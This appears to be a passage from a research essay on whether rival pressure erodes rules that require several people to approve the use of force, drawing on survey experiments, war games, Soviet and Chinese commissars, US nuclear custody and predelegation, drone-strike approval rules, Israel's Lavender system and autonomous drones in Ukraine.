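Later American experiments on prisoners of war did vary the enemy's behaviour. People were more willing to abuse prisoners if the enemy did so too. The effect was largest among those who believed that the United States had a legal duty to treat prisoners humanely, who seem to have understood the law as a bargain that the enemy could break. This agrees with Morrow's finding that states respond more strongly to each other's violations when both have ratified the treaty. Earlier experiments missed the effect because their comparison group heard nothing about the enemy, and some people in such a group may assume that the enemy behaves badly.

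People seem to judge foreign wars differently from their own country's. In 2019 researchers gave about 6,250 people in France, Britain and the United States a fictional foreign civil war, in which the government and the rebels each either followed or violated the laws of war. On a scale from 0 to 1, Americans' approval of the government averaged about 0.57 if it followed the law and 0.42 if it did not. The gap did not depend on what the other side had done. So people may accept "they did it first" from their own government but not from someone else's. This is only a guess, because the two sets of experiments asked different questions about different wars. If it is right, the excuse would help a government that drops a restraint more at home than with its allies.

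### Stigmatised weapons and military advantage

Many experiments on nuclear weapons vary the weapon's usefulness but not the enemy's conduct. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how to destroy an al-Qaeda laboratory that was building a nuclear bomb. Roughly a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when it was as likely to succeed as a conventional one, and roughly half did when it was twice as likely.

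Sagan and Valentino followed this with *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), which asked respondents to imagine that Iran had attacked an American warship and the United States had invaded. They could choose to continue a ground war that would kill 20,000 Americans or to drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and support fell only to 48 per cent if it would kill two million.

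Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the study with more neutral wording. UMass Amherst, Carpenter's university, reports that they found the original highly misleading, and that Americans do care about protecting civilians. *Breaking Bad?*, by Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, goes further and tests whether surveys of this kind weaken people's sensitivity to the laws of war, or even change what people think the laws are. A respondent who has to choose between two terrible options, one of them illegal, might reasonably conclude that it is normal for a government to consider the illegal one.

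I find the criticism convincing about the percentages. It is less of a problem for the comparison between versions, because everyone in the earlier laboratory experiment read much the same wording and the share choosing the nuclear strike still rose as the strike's advantage grew.

Dill and Schubiger's *Attitudes toward the Use of Force* helps explain which advantages matter. They asked 3,000 Americans to weigh military, moral and legal demands against one another. The answers were consistent with several core rules of international law, even though nobody had told respondents that legality was at stake, but respondents put saving American soldiers ahead of both law and morality. This is a problem for limits on autonomous weapons, because sparing soldiers is one of the main arguments for buying them.

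In repeated-game terms, these studies measure the temptation to break a limit, not what people do after the enemy has broken it.

### Autonomous weapons that a rival already has

Carpenter found in 2013 that about 55 per cent of American adults opposed autonomous weapons. Most military personnel in her survey also opposed them, and people who were unsure leaned towards caution, as she recounts in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016).

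Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, then ran two survey experiments, published in 2016, to test how firm this opposition was. Americans were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if doing so would protect American troops. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, quotes him as saying that moral qualms go away "all of a sudden" once adversaries are deploying the technology. That claim is too strong, because a shift in the average shows that some people changed their answers but gives little evidence about the qualms of those who did not.

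Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only arguments in favour of autonomous weapons. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replies that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He accepts that no version described them as definitely worse, and says he left this out because Carpenter's survey had already shown that people began opposed. His respondents were an unrepresentative convenience sample, although their starting views resembled those in her survey. He also points out that most people know little about the subject and that governments and campaigners know much more, so public opinion will depend a good deal on how those groups present it.

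The result has held up in larger and more recent samples. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report a 2025 Gallup poll in which 39 per cent of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. When asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. The poll was not a randomized experiment, and the wording of the second question may have exaggerated the change by so plainly inviting a different answer.

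*AI on the Battlefield?* reports an experiment with 2,500 Americans in which learning that rivals or allies were already developing AI weapons raised support for those weapons. Fear alone probably doesn't explain the effect of allies, because Americans have little reason to fear their allies' weapons. People may also take a friendly country's choice as a sign that the weapon is acceptable, or worry about falling behind any country, even an ally.

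In the same experiment, competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Respondents who wanted to match a rival could still want an agreement binding both, which is sensible in a prisoner's dilemma. The finding is less reassuring for an approval rule, which may well have to hold without an agreement.

### What else moves opinion

Accuracy, as well as a rival's weapons, can change people's minds about autonomous weapons. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 999 Americans chose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a United Nations operation against insurgents. Support for the autonomous drone rose quickly once it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Making officers explicitly responsible for mistakes did not increase support for it.

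Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The risk of error had similar effects in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The enemy's weapons seem to matter more than its identity, but this experiment can't confirm that because it did not vary the weapons.

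*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey, conducted in January 2026 with 9,000 people in nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from finding evacuation routes to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country, but the average answer leaned against it only in Britain, where it was 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7.

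Jungherr and colleagues did not tell respondents what a rival was doing, so their evidence on rival pressure is indirect, and it is also mixed. People who distrusted Russia were more favourable to military AI in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, but the effect was small. Going from complete trust in Russia to none would raise support by about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, while one extra point of belief in AI's benefits raised it by 0.45. People with little confidence in the international order were slightly less supportive than others, although they might be expected to want every weapon available.

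People who thought AI was dangerous were also somewhat more supportive of its military use. They may think their own country needs a technology because it is dangerous, or they may see AI as important in both good and bad ways. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

Some people's opposition is probably more fragile than others'. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of people's views depends on moral conviction and on whether they care about the weapon's inherent nature or its results. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill has no reason to change their mind when China builds one that does, but someone who worries about malfunctions may change theirs after a good demonstration. The main argument for requiring several approvers is also about results, namely fewer coups, so most of its supporters may likewise be open to changing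 their minds.

Polls that don't mention rivals can therefore overstate how secure public support for an approval rule is. In March 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, three quarters of 2,200 American adults wanted meaningful human judgment in the use of lethal force, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a press release from an advocacy group. A government that wanted to drop the requirement would bring up rivals. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) notes that the Gallup question about other countries resembles how American defence officials already talk about competition with China.

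### Officials and experts in war games

War games come closer than surveys to the setting in which leaders approve attacks. Survey respondents are members of the public, who don't make such decisions, and they spend a few minutes alone with a paragraph of text. War game players take the roles of leaders or advisers, argue with one another, and see their opponent respond.

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly examines declassified records of war games played by American officials and officers during the Cold War. He reports that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. This contrasts markedly with the public's answers about Iran. Fear of retaliation in kind cannot explain restraint towards a country without the bomb, so the games resemble the American debate over gas in the summer of 1945.

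The games were not strict experiments, because nobody assigned the scenarios at random and the organisers wrote them to explore the problems of the day. Players also had colleagues and superiors in the room, and an official who chose to use nuclear weapons in a game might have damaged his reputation for no benefit. But that pressure is partly what makes the games informative, since leaders also make real decisions in front of colleagues, as Churchill did over gas.

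For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a game with 580 players, in which each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a crisis with another. They randomly varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether it learned that its own system was vulnerable to such an attack. This made four versions of the game.

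Players who might lose control of their nuclear weapons mostly did not fire them first, despite the classic fear that a government in that position would. Schneider and colleagues found a greater danger in the confidence of teams with a cyber weapon, who were drawn to more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces. They also found a weaker effect that bears directly on approval rules. Vulnerable teams were more inclined to give subordinates advance permission to launch, or to automate the launch, as real governments have sometimes done.

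Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing rival pressure affecting an approval rule. A weakness in the communications between leaders and weapons was enough to make some teams loosen control, without the enemy abandoning a rule of its own or even attacking. A rule that needs several approvers depends on more of these communications, so backup links and approvers in different places might protect it better than any promise from the enemy.

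Players decided in teams, so the study contains far fewer than 580 independent decisions. The treatment varied a capability rather than an act, so the study can't show how teams would have reacted to news that the enemy had automated its own launches. Teams that chose automation also did not have to build the system, pay for it or live with its risks.

### What the hypothetical choices leave out

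The experiments are strong evidence that people who learn that an enemy abuses prisoners or is building autonomous weapons become more willing to do the same. Random assignment rules out the possibility that they were more warlike to begin with. In the Gallup figures, the change was large enough to turn minority support into majority support.

But these studies measure the pull of a rival's conduct without most of what would resist it. None of the autonomous weapons surveys asked whether two people or five should have to approve an order, and none mentioned coups. Schneider's fictional cabinets could not be overthrown by their own forces. Participants were shown the military disadvantages of restraint but not the protection it could offer at home. A respondent who read that the same drones could surround the legislature might answer quite differently.

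These experiments also can't show how opinions become decisions. Marshall's gas proposal stalled in 1945 even as public support for gas was growing, and the admirals discarded the submarine rule in 1941 before the public could have had a view. Surveys leave out objections from advisers such as Admiral Leahy and standing pledges that somebody would have to withdraw first.

War also adds pressures that the experiments leave out. Respondents have not lost a relative or a city, or heard the same warning every morning for years. Because the experiments leave out both this fear and the people who would defend a rule, they could either understate or overstate the danger to it.

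A better test would use serving officers and legislative staff, and would vary whether the enemy had dropped its own approval rule, how many minutes of delay the rule caused, and whether the briefing mentioned the rule's domestic purpose. It should also let one player refuse to sign, and record how the others then treat that player.

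## Historical rules that required more than one person to approve force

Governments have faced a choice similar to the one in Schneider's war game, between keeping control of weapons at the top and giving it to the people nearest the enemy. Some had rules requiring a second person's agreement. The Soviet and Chinese armies gave each commander a political partner, and the United States first left its atomic bombs with a civilian agency and later made its missile crews work in pairs.

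### Commissars in the Red Army

In the Russian Civil War, the Bolsheviks relied on many former tsarist officers whom they did not trust. They attached a political commissar to each commander, and an order was valid only if both signed it. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Concerned About Army's Loyalty, Putin Boosts Role of Political Commissars* says a commissar could also countermand the officer's orders or remove him. From 1925, as the party trained its own commanders, it gradually let them command alone. Stalin brought the commissars back in 1937, during his purge of the officer corps.

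The government then abolished dual command, restored it and abolished it again in little more than two years. It first abolished dual command on 12 August 1940, after the army had fought badly against Finland. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet justified this in its decree, *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940), by stating that the commissars had done their basic job and that commanders had grown much stronger. A deputy for political affairs, subordinate to the commander, took over the political work.

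Germany invaded on 22 June 1941 and soon destroyed most of the Soviet forces in Belarus. The commissars returned on 16 July. According to the decree that restored them, the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941), war had made a commander's work more complicated and he needed help. Distrust of commanders was probably at least as important a reason. The decree made the commissar responsible for military tasks "equally with the commander" and required him to exercise "rigid control" over how the unit carried out the high command's orders. That day Stalin's defence committee also announced the arrest of General Dmitry Pavlov, who had commanded in Belarus, and a firing squad shot him within a week.

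The Soviet Union abolished military commissars for the last time on 9 October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942) traced the system to "a certain distrust for the commanding cadres". It said that commanders had since proved their devotion in battle, and that keeping the commissars could become "a drag" on running the troops. TIME's *World Battlefronts* reported that officers no longer had to consult a political colleague before making a decision.

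The worst defeats in the Red Army's history led Stalin to bring the commissars back, which doesn't fit the simple prediction that a dangerous enemy makes a government drop its second approver. Invasion made slow decisions more dangerous, but it also gave Stalin more reason to fear that officers would surrender or turn against him. He gave up dual command fifteen months later, when the Germans had reached the Volga but he had more confidence in his generals.

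By then Stalin also had easier ways to control officers. The new political deputies reported through their own chain of command, and the secret police had informers in the units. Lone Sentry, a website of wartime military documents, describes how Stalin began to reward officers with discounts in state shops and, in January 1943, the shoulder boards of the old imperial army. Above the division, a party representative kept his seat on the military council and signed major orders with the commander, as Nikita Khrushchev did at Stalingrad. The requirement for a second signature therefore survived where commanders had enough troops to threaten the government.

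Soviet commissars countersigned officers' orders to protect Stalin from them, but nobody countersigned Stalin's own orders. The rule that Forethought proposes would also have to protect the country from its ruler.

### Why China kept its commissars

The Chinese Communist Party built its army on a similar model in the late 1920s and has kept that model since. A Chinese regiment has a commander and a political commissar of equal standing. Both sit on a party committee, and the commissar is usually its secretary. The committee decides important matters, then the commander carries out the military decisions and the commissar carries out the political ones. In an emergency, the officers in charge may act at once and answer to the committee afterwards.

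The Chinese army fought the United States in Korea with this system and kept it. The emergency exception probably helped the system last, and so did the army's origins. The party had created its own officer corps, and men often moved between commander and commissar posts, so Chinese commissars had less reason to suspect their commanders than the first Soviet commissars did. Some officers in the 1950s wanted to copy the Soviet system of one-man command, but party leaders refused. China has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it is unclear how well committees would cope with fast missile and drone attacks. In such a war, an army could comply with the rule while treating almost every decision as an emergency.

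Dual command also gave Chinese citizens little protection. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other officers took the army into the city, and a court sentenced Xu to five years in prison. Commanders and commissars answered to the same leaders, who could replace anyone who refused.

### What coup prevention costs in battle

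In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examines how such controls can weaken an army in battle. She looks at promotion, training, decision-making and communication between units. A ruler who fears a coup tends to promote loyal officers over able ones, restrict large exercises, require commanders to get permission from the capital before they move, and discourage them from talking to one another. These measures make a conspiracy harder to organise, but they also make it harder for infantry, tanks and artillery to fight together.

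Talmadge compares North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq. She also compares units within one army, which removes many differences in wealth and culture from the comparison. South Vietnam's 1st Division, stationed far from the capital, fought better than the 5th Division near Saigon, where the president had more reason to care about a commander's loyalty.

Iraq loosened control of its commanders in the middle of a war. Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980 and kept tight control of his commanders for years, even as Iraq lost battles to an enemy with fewer working tanks and aircraft. In February 1986 Iran captured the Fao peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Gulf. Saddam then promoted more capable officers, allowed realistic training and let commanders in his best units make more decisions. In April 1988 those units retook Fao in less than two days. Iraq's gas, American intelligence and Iran's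 exhaustion also contributed, so the new practices explain only part of the victory. But the change in how the Iraqis fought is hard to explain by equipment alone.

Saddam kept restrictions against coups through more than five years of a dangerous war, which is evidence that such rules can survive severe pressure from a rival when they protect the person who could abolish them. After the war, he sidelined some of his successful generals. He would not have had the same reason to keep a rule that restrained him.

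Talmadge's cases also don't show how much harm an approval requirement does on its own. Iraqi commanders needed permission for small movements, but they also suffered from poor training and from rivals promoted for their loyalty. A government could require several approvals for a major operation without copying the rest of that system.

### Civilian custody of the atomic bomb

The first American agreement on using atomic weapons gave Britain a veto. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec that neither country would use them against a third party "without each other's consent". Britain consented to their use against Japan in July 1945. By early 1946 officials had reduced the requirement from consent to consultation, and in 1948 a new arrangement cancelled it, according to President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*. When the British prime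 minister asked for a written commitment during the Korean War, Truman said only that he wanted to keep him informed.

This veto was lost before the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, so rival pressure cannot explain its loss. American leaders wanted freedom of action even without a nuclear rival. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) quotes a 1951 State Department paper that said the president's authority "should be in no way limited by commitments to others".

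Truman had a different reason for keeping control of the atomic bomb from his generals. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he barred further atomic attacks without his express authorisation. The Arms Control Association recounts that scientists who distrusted the military lobbied for civilian control. A 1946 law gave custody of the bombs to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. In July 1948 Truman told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb.

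Bombs had no locks then, so whoever had one could set it off. Under civilian custody, a general who wanted to use a bomb without permission first had to get one from the commission. But the commission could not veto an order from the president, who still decided alone whether to use a bomb.

The arrangement also did little to slow the military at first. In the late 1940s the Strategic Air Command, which would have delivered the bombs, expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war. By 1957 it expected to need two hours, and a handover between two agencies had become a serious delay. The military had wanted custody all along. A Defense Department paper in the collection of ICAAD, a human rights group, argued that atomic weapons were "not basically different" from others and that forces needed them at hand to be ready.

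The civilians lost custody in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 1950 | Truman gives the military 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear cores, for training |
| August 1950 | The United States begins moving bomb parts without cores to British bases |
| April 1951 | Truman authorises the transfer of complete bombs to the air force; no more than nine go, to Guam |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower releases enough nuclear cores to match the assemblies that the military already has |
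| April 1956 | Eisenhower orders the automatic transfer of the whole stockpile in an emergency |
| 1960–61 | Transfers leave less than 10 per cent of the stockpile with the commission |

The Korean War prompted the 1951 transfer. According to Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, Truman feared that Chinese and Soviet forces gathering near Korea would drive the Americans out. He decided on the transfer without first consulting the commission. Nuclear Secrecy Blog describes the whole process as a series of "little, tiny decisions". The RAF moved from bombing oil plants to bombing city centres in a similar way. The commission made its last concerted effort to defend civilian control in 1956, according to a history sent to the White House in 1961 (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*).

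New bomb designs also undermined the rule. Civilians could store the nuclear core of an early bomb separately, but later weapons had their cores sealed inside. Separate custody then meant keeping the entire weapon away from the forces that might need it.

### Eisenhower's advance permission

Custody of the weapons did not give commanders the right to use them, but Eisenhower gave some commanders that right in advance, a practice called predelegation. He feared a surprise attack at a time when the United States had poor early warning and unreliable communications. At a February 1956 meeting, he asked his advisers to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him, and suggested that the commander would use every weapon he had.

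That April Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that he then gave wider permission to other commanders, including the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could respond with nuclear weapons to a major attack, even a non-nuclear one, if they had no time or means to reach the president. If Soviet tanks had suddenly overwhelmed American troops in West Germany, the commander there could have started a nuclear war.

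Eisenhower worried about the wording of the instructions and revised it repeatedly. He thought delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. The permission lasted only until someone could reach the president or his successor. If the Soviets attacked American forces abroad but not the United States, commanders could strike the attacking forces but not Soviet territory, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that obtains secret government documents.

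In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a subordinate who could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy still left in place the instructions that permitted subordinates to use nuclear weapons in that situation. Johnson approved nearly the same instructions in March 1964, and later that year he publicly denied that any such permission existed.

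The orders in force by 1968 were worse than Bundy's warning suggested. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental and only one of them was responsible. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, reproduces the record of an October 1968 meeting at which Johnson's advisers urged him to change the orders. One of them told him, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the change the next day. By then Soviet forces could have destroyed much of the United States in return, so a rival's growing strength had become a reason for tighter control.

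The commander of North American air defence kept limited advance permission to use nuclear weapons until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Knight-Boyle concludes that the United States eliminated predelegation entirely, while Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether any of it survived. Even if Knight-Boyle is right, the exception Eisenhower made because he feared a surprise attack took 36 years to disappear. Better warning and communications made it less necessary, but no one removed it promptly.

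### Locks and pairs of officers

The United States had also placed nuclear weapons with its European allies, and Kennedy feared that an ally might seize one or that a disturbed soldier might fire one. He halted further deliveries until he had a plan for locks. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

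Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, had described two kinds of lock for nuclear weapons. An electromechanical lock would keep a bomb or missile warhead inoperable until someone entered a numerical code. Some bombs would get a simpler combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Wiesner thought the locks would deter unauthorised use by troops in a crisis, but he could not guarantee that they would stop a thief who had enough time.

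He also answered the objection about speed by arguing that the government could keep the codes at any level of command and, in a crisis, release them to the American officer guarding the weapon, who would then be as ready as before. Locks were therefore an easier alternative to civilian custody, since the troops could keep the weapons while someone else kept the codes. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a congressional committee that had pressed for such devices after inspecting NATO bases, put the funding request at $23.3 million.

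A lock's protection depends on who controls its code, though. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that the Strategic Air Command had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the codes could not delay a launch. The air force denied this. Until 1997, the navy's missile submarines could launch without a code from outside, because an attack might have cut them off from whoever held it. A launch instead required several crew members to cooperate.

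Two-person procedures work alongside the locks. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes the air force's stated aim of ensuring that "a lone individual" cannot carry out an incorrect or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon. In a missile launch centre, two officers have to turn keys set too far apart for one person to reach both. For Minuteman missiles, their action counts as a single "launch vote", and a launch normally needs a vote from another crew.

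These officers check that an order is authentic and are then supposed to carry it out. Requiring both to agree stops either from starting a war alone, but it does not let them decide whether the war is a good idea.

A Soviet submarine came closer to having several people decide in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships were dropping practice depth charges near B-59, which had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled that the captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, then consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, and surfaced instead. Popular accounts add that the rules required all three to agree, but the evidence for such a rule is poor. The captain of another submarine in the group also doubted Orlov's story. If Orlov was right, the episode shows that colleagues in the same room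 can calm a commander, whether or not a rule requires their agreement.

### Why only the president decides

The US president can order a nuclear attack without anyone's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, military leaders can give advice and question whether an order is legal, but neither they nor Congress can overrule it. A nuclear order can start with the president, whereas bombing targets in Vietnam had to pass several officials before they reached President Johnson.

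Truman created this power to keep generals from using the bomb too readily. Its defenders now justify it by the need to decide quickly. A missile from Russia could arrive in about thirty minutes, and one from a submarine in perhaps half that time. After the military detected the attack and briefed the president, he might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch before the United States lost missiles or communications.

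That is a strong argument against a second approver if the president wants to retaliate before an incoming attack lands. It is much weaker if the president is willing to wait, because American submarines would probably survive the attack and could retaliate later. It hardly applies when the United States is considering using nuclear weapons first, so some members of Congress have proposed restrictions on first use that would leave the president free to answer an incoming attack alone.

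The public might support a change. Knight-Boyle cites a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. But Burr (2025), in *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'*, saw little prospect of reform while one party controlled all the main institutions of government. Locks on nuclear weapons let a president control thousands of them through subordinates he has never met, which removed one practical reason for sharing authority without restraining the president.

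### The tear gas order of 1975

The American rule on tear gas and herbicides covered weapons of much less military value. *Executive Order 11850* (Ford, 1975) renounced the first use of herbicides in war except to clear vegetation in and around American bases. It also renounced the first use of riot-control agents except "in defensive military modes to save lives". Its examples were controlling rioting prisoners, dealing with attackers who hid behind civilians, rescuing downed aircrews, and protecting convoys behind the lines. Ford kept the requirement, which Iklé had described to senators in 1974, that the president approve any use in war beforehand.

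The order came out of a bargain with the Senate. Many senators thought the Geneva Protocol banned these chemicals, but the administration was unwilling to accept that interpretation. Ford kept the administration's legal position but gave up most of the disputed uses, and the Senate agreed to ratification. In 1997, the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention on condition that the president not alter or eliminate the order. Ford's rule therefore had a defender outside the executive branch, unlike Eisenhower's secret instructions.

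A president could still loosen the rule by giving broad permission. In February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained to Congress that the restrictions on riot-control agents were a "straitjacket". In April, newspapers reported that President George W. Bush had authorised American forces to use tear gas in Iraq. Like predelegation, approval in advance can satisfy the rule while letting someone else decide on a particular attack.

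The order also applied only to the armed forces. In May 2005 guards from Blackwater, a private company working for the State Department, dropped tear gas on a crowded checkpoint in Baghdad, exposing Iraqis and American soldiers to a gas that the soldiers would have needed permission to use.

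## Approval rules for air strikes and autonomous weapons today

Ford's tear gas order lasted through later presidencies partly because the Senate had a stake in it. No institution has had a similar stake in the American rules on who may approve air strikes outside declared war zones, and each new president since 2013 has replaced them.

### American strikes outside declared war zones

President Barack Obama signed the first full set of these rules in May 2013. They covered drone strikes and raids against suspected terrorists in countries such as Yemen and Somalia, but not in places like Afghanistan, where American forces were openly fighting. The target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, and officials needed near certainty that the strike would not harm civilians.

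The approval process came unusually close to requiring several people to agree. Lawyers and officials from several agencies first reviewed a proposed target. The head of the agency that wanted to attack could then approve it only if the president's other senior security officials all agreed. If they disagreed, or if the target was an American, the president decided. Because these officials all worked for the president, the rule could restrain the military and the CIA but not him.

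| Date | President | Who approved a strike | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Obama | Senior officials if unanimous, otherwise the president | Imminent threat to Americans, near certainty of no civilian harm |
| October 2017 | Trump | Commanders, within a plan for each country | No imminent threat needed, near certainty of no civilian harm but with exceptions |
| January 2021 | Biden | The White House, during a review of the rules | Temporary |
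| October 2022 | Biden | The president approved each person as a target, with exceptions such as defending partner forces | Near certainty about the target's identity and about civilians |
| Early 2025 | Trump | Commanders again | A wider range of people could be targets |

CBS News reported in February 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed a directive loosening White House oversight of air strikes. American strikes in Somalia then rose from about ten in 2024 to more than a hundred in 2025. Looser approval rules probably contributed, but so did American air support for a large Somali offensive against the Islamic State.

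Rival pressure explains little of this history. Al-Shabaab, the main target in Somalia, never had approval rules of its own to abandon, and nothing it did explains why the American rules tightened in January 2021 and loosened four years later. Both changes followed elections. Officials who loosened the rules argued that reviews in Washington were slow and let targets escape, but other presidents had accepted the same delays. Obama's 2016 exception for the Libyan city of Sirte looks more like a response to the enemy, because local forces were fighting the Islamic State there street by street.

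In September 2025 the United States also began attacking boats in the Caribbean that it said were carrying drugs. The first attack killed eleven people. Two of them survived the initial strike and died in a second one, which an admiral ordered. By the end of the year the campaign had killed more than a hundred people. The administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The cartels were not threatening to win a war against the United States, so this too was a government's choice rather than a concession to pressure from a dangerous rival.

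The public learned of most of these rules late. The Obama administration released its guidance in 2016, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued for it. Trump's 2017 rules came out only in 2021, after Biden had suspended them. Until the rules were released, Congress and the courts could not quote them in public, so they could hardly defend the limits the rules set.

Approval also fails when the approvers have bad information. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a bombing at the city's airport had killed thirteen American service members. American crews expecting another bombing followed the target's car for about eight hours and mistook ordinary errands for preparations for an attack. The Air Force inspector general blamed confirmation bias, among other errors.

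In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), an American officer, describes a similar mistake on the ground during a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He authorised the two teams to fire, and two American Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close combat, although he thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him. His story also matters for rules that require several approvers, because three people who rely on the same mistaken report add very little protection against error, even if they might still refuse an order to attack their own parliament.

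### Israeli approvals after October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and other armed groups from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 250 hostages. The New York Times reported in December 2024, after interviewing more than a hundred Israeli soldiers and officials, that the Israeli military had loosened its approval rules on the afternoon of the attack. A new order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on thousands of ordinary fighters and minor military sites if each put no more than twenty civilians at risk. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often had to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians before they could approve it. They could sometimes risk about five civilians, and only rarely ten or more.

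The order lowered the rank needed to approve a strike and raised the number of civilians a strike could endanger. On a few occasions, senior commanders approved attacks on Hamas leaders that they expected to endanger more than a hundred civilians. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its forces had obeyed the law.

Israel's argument for looser rules rests partly on rival pressure. Hamas fought from among civilians, so a strict limit on civilian casualties protected its fighters, much as the prohibited zones around Hanoi protected North Vietnamese missile batteries. But Hamas had fought that way in earlier conflicts with Israel, when the stricter limits held. This time the attack on Israel was larger, which made Israelis angrier and more afraid that Hezbollah in Lebanon would join in. Israeli commanders also wanted to hit many targets quickly.

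In November 2023 the Israeli military began tightening some of the rules again. For instance, it halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger in an attack on a low-ranking fighter. The Times linked the change to foreign criticism and a wish to save ammunition. Hamas had offered no restraint in return. Thousands of people in Gaza had already died by then. Still, the change came while the fighting continued, so a government can evidently restore part of a limit during a war.

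Formal approval did not guarantee a real review. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, mostly checking that the target was a man, and described his role as "a stamp of approval". The officers knew that the system was wrong about one time in ten. At that rate of review, one person could approve all 37,000 targets in roughly 206 hours.

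The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence. Outsiders cannot settle that dispute. If the officers' account is right, a second approver would have caught few of the errors, because he would have seen the same output and had only another twenty seconds to question it.

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

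By all accounts, people still carried out the attacks when Lavender was used. In Ukraine, drones have begun to choose targets without an operator. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes what were probably the first killings by such weapons. About two years earlier, ten Ukrainian drones flew into a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two Russian soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that autonomous drones may have attacked retreating fighters in Libya, but did not establish that they had killed anyone.

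In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building on the way and exploded near people taking shelter. Forensic analysis showed it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

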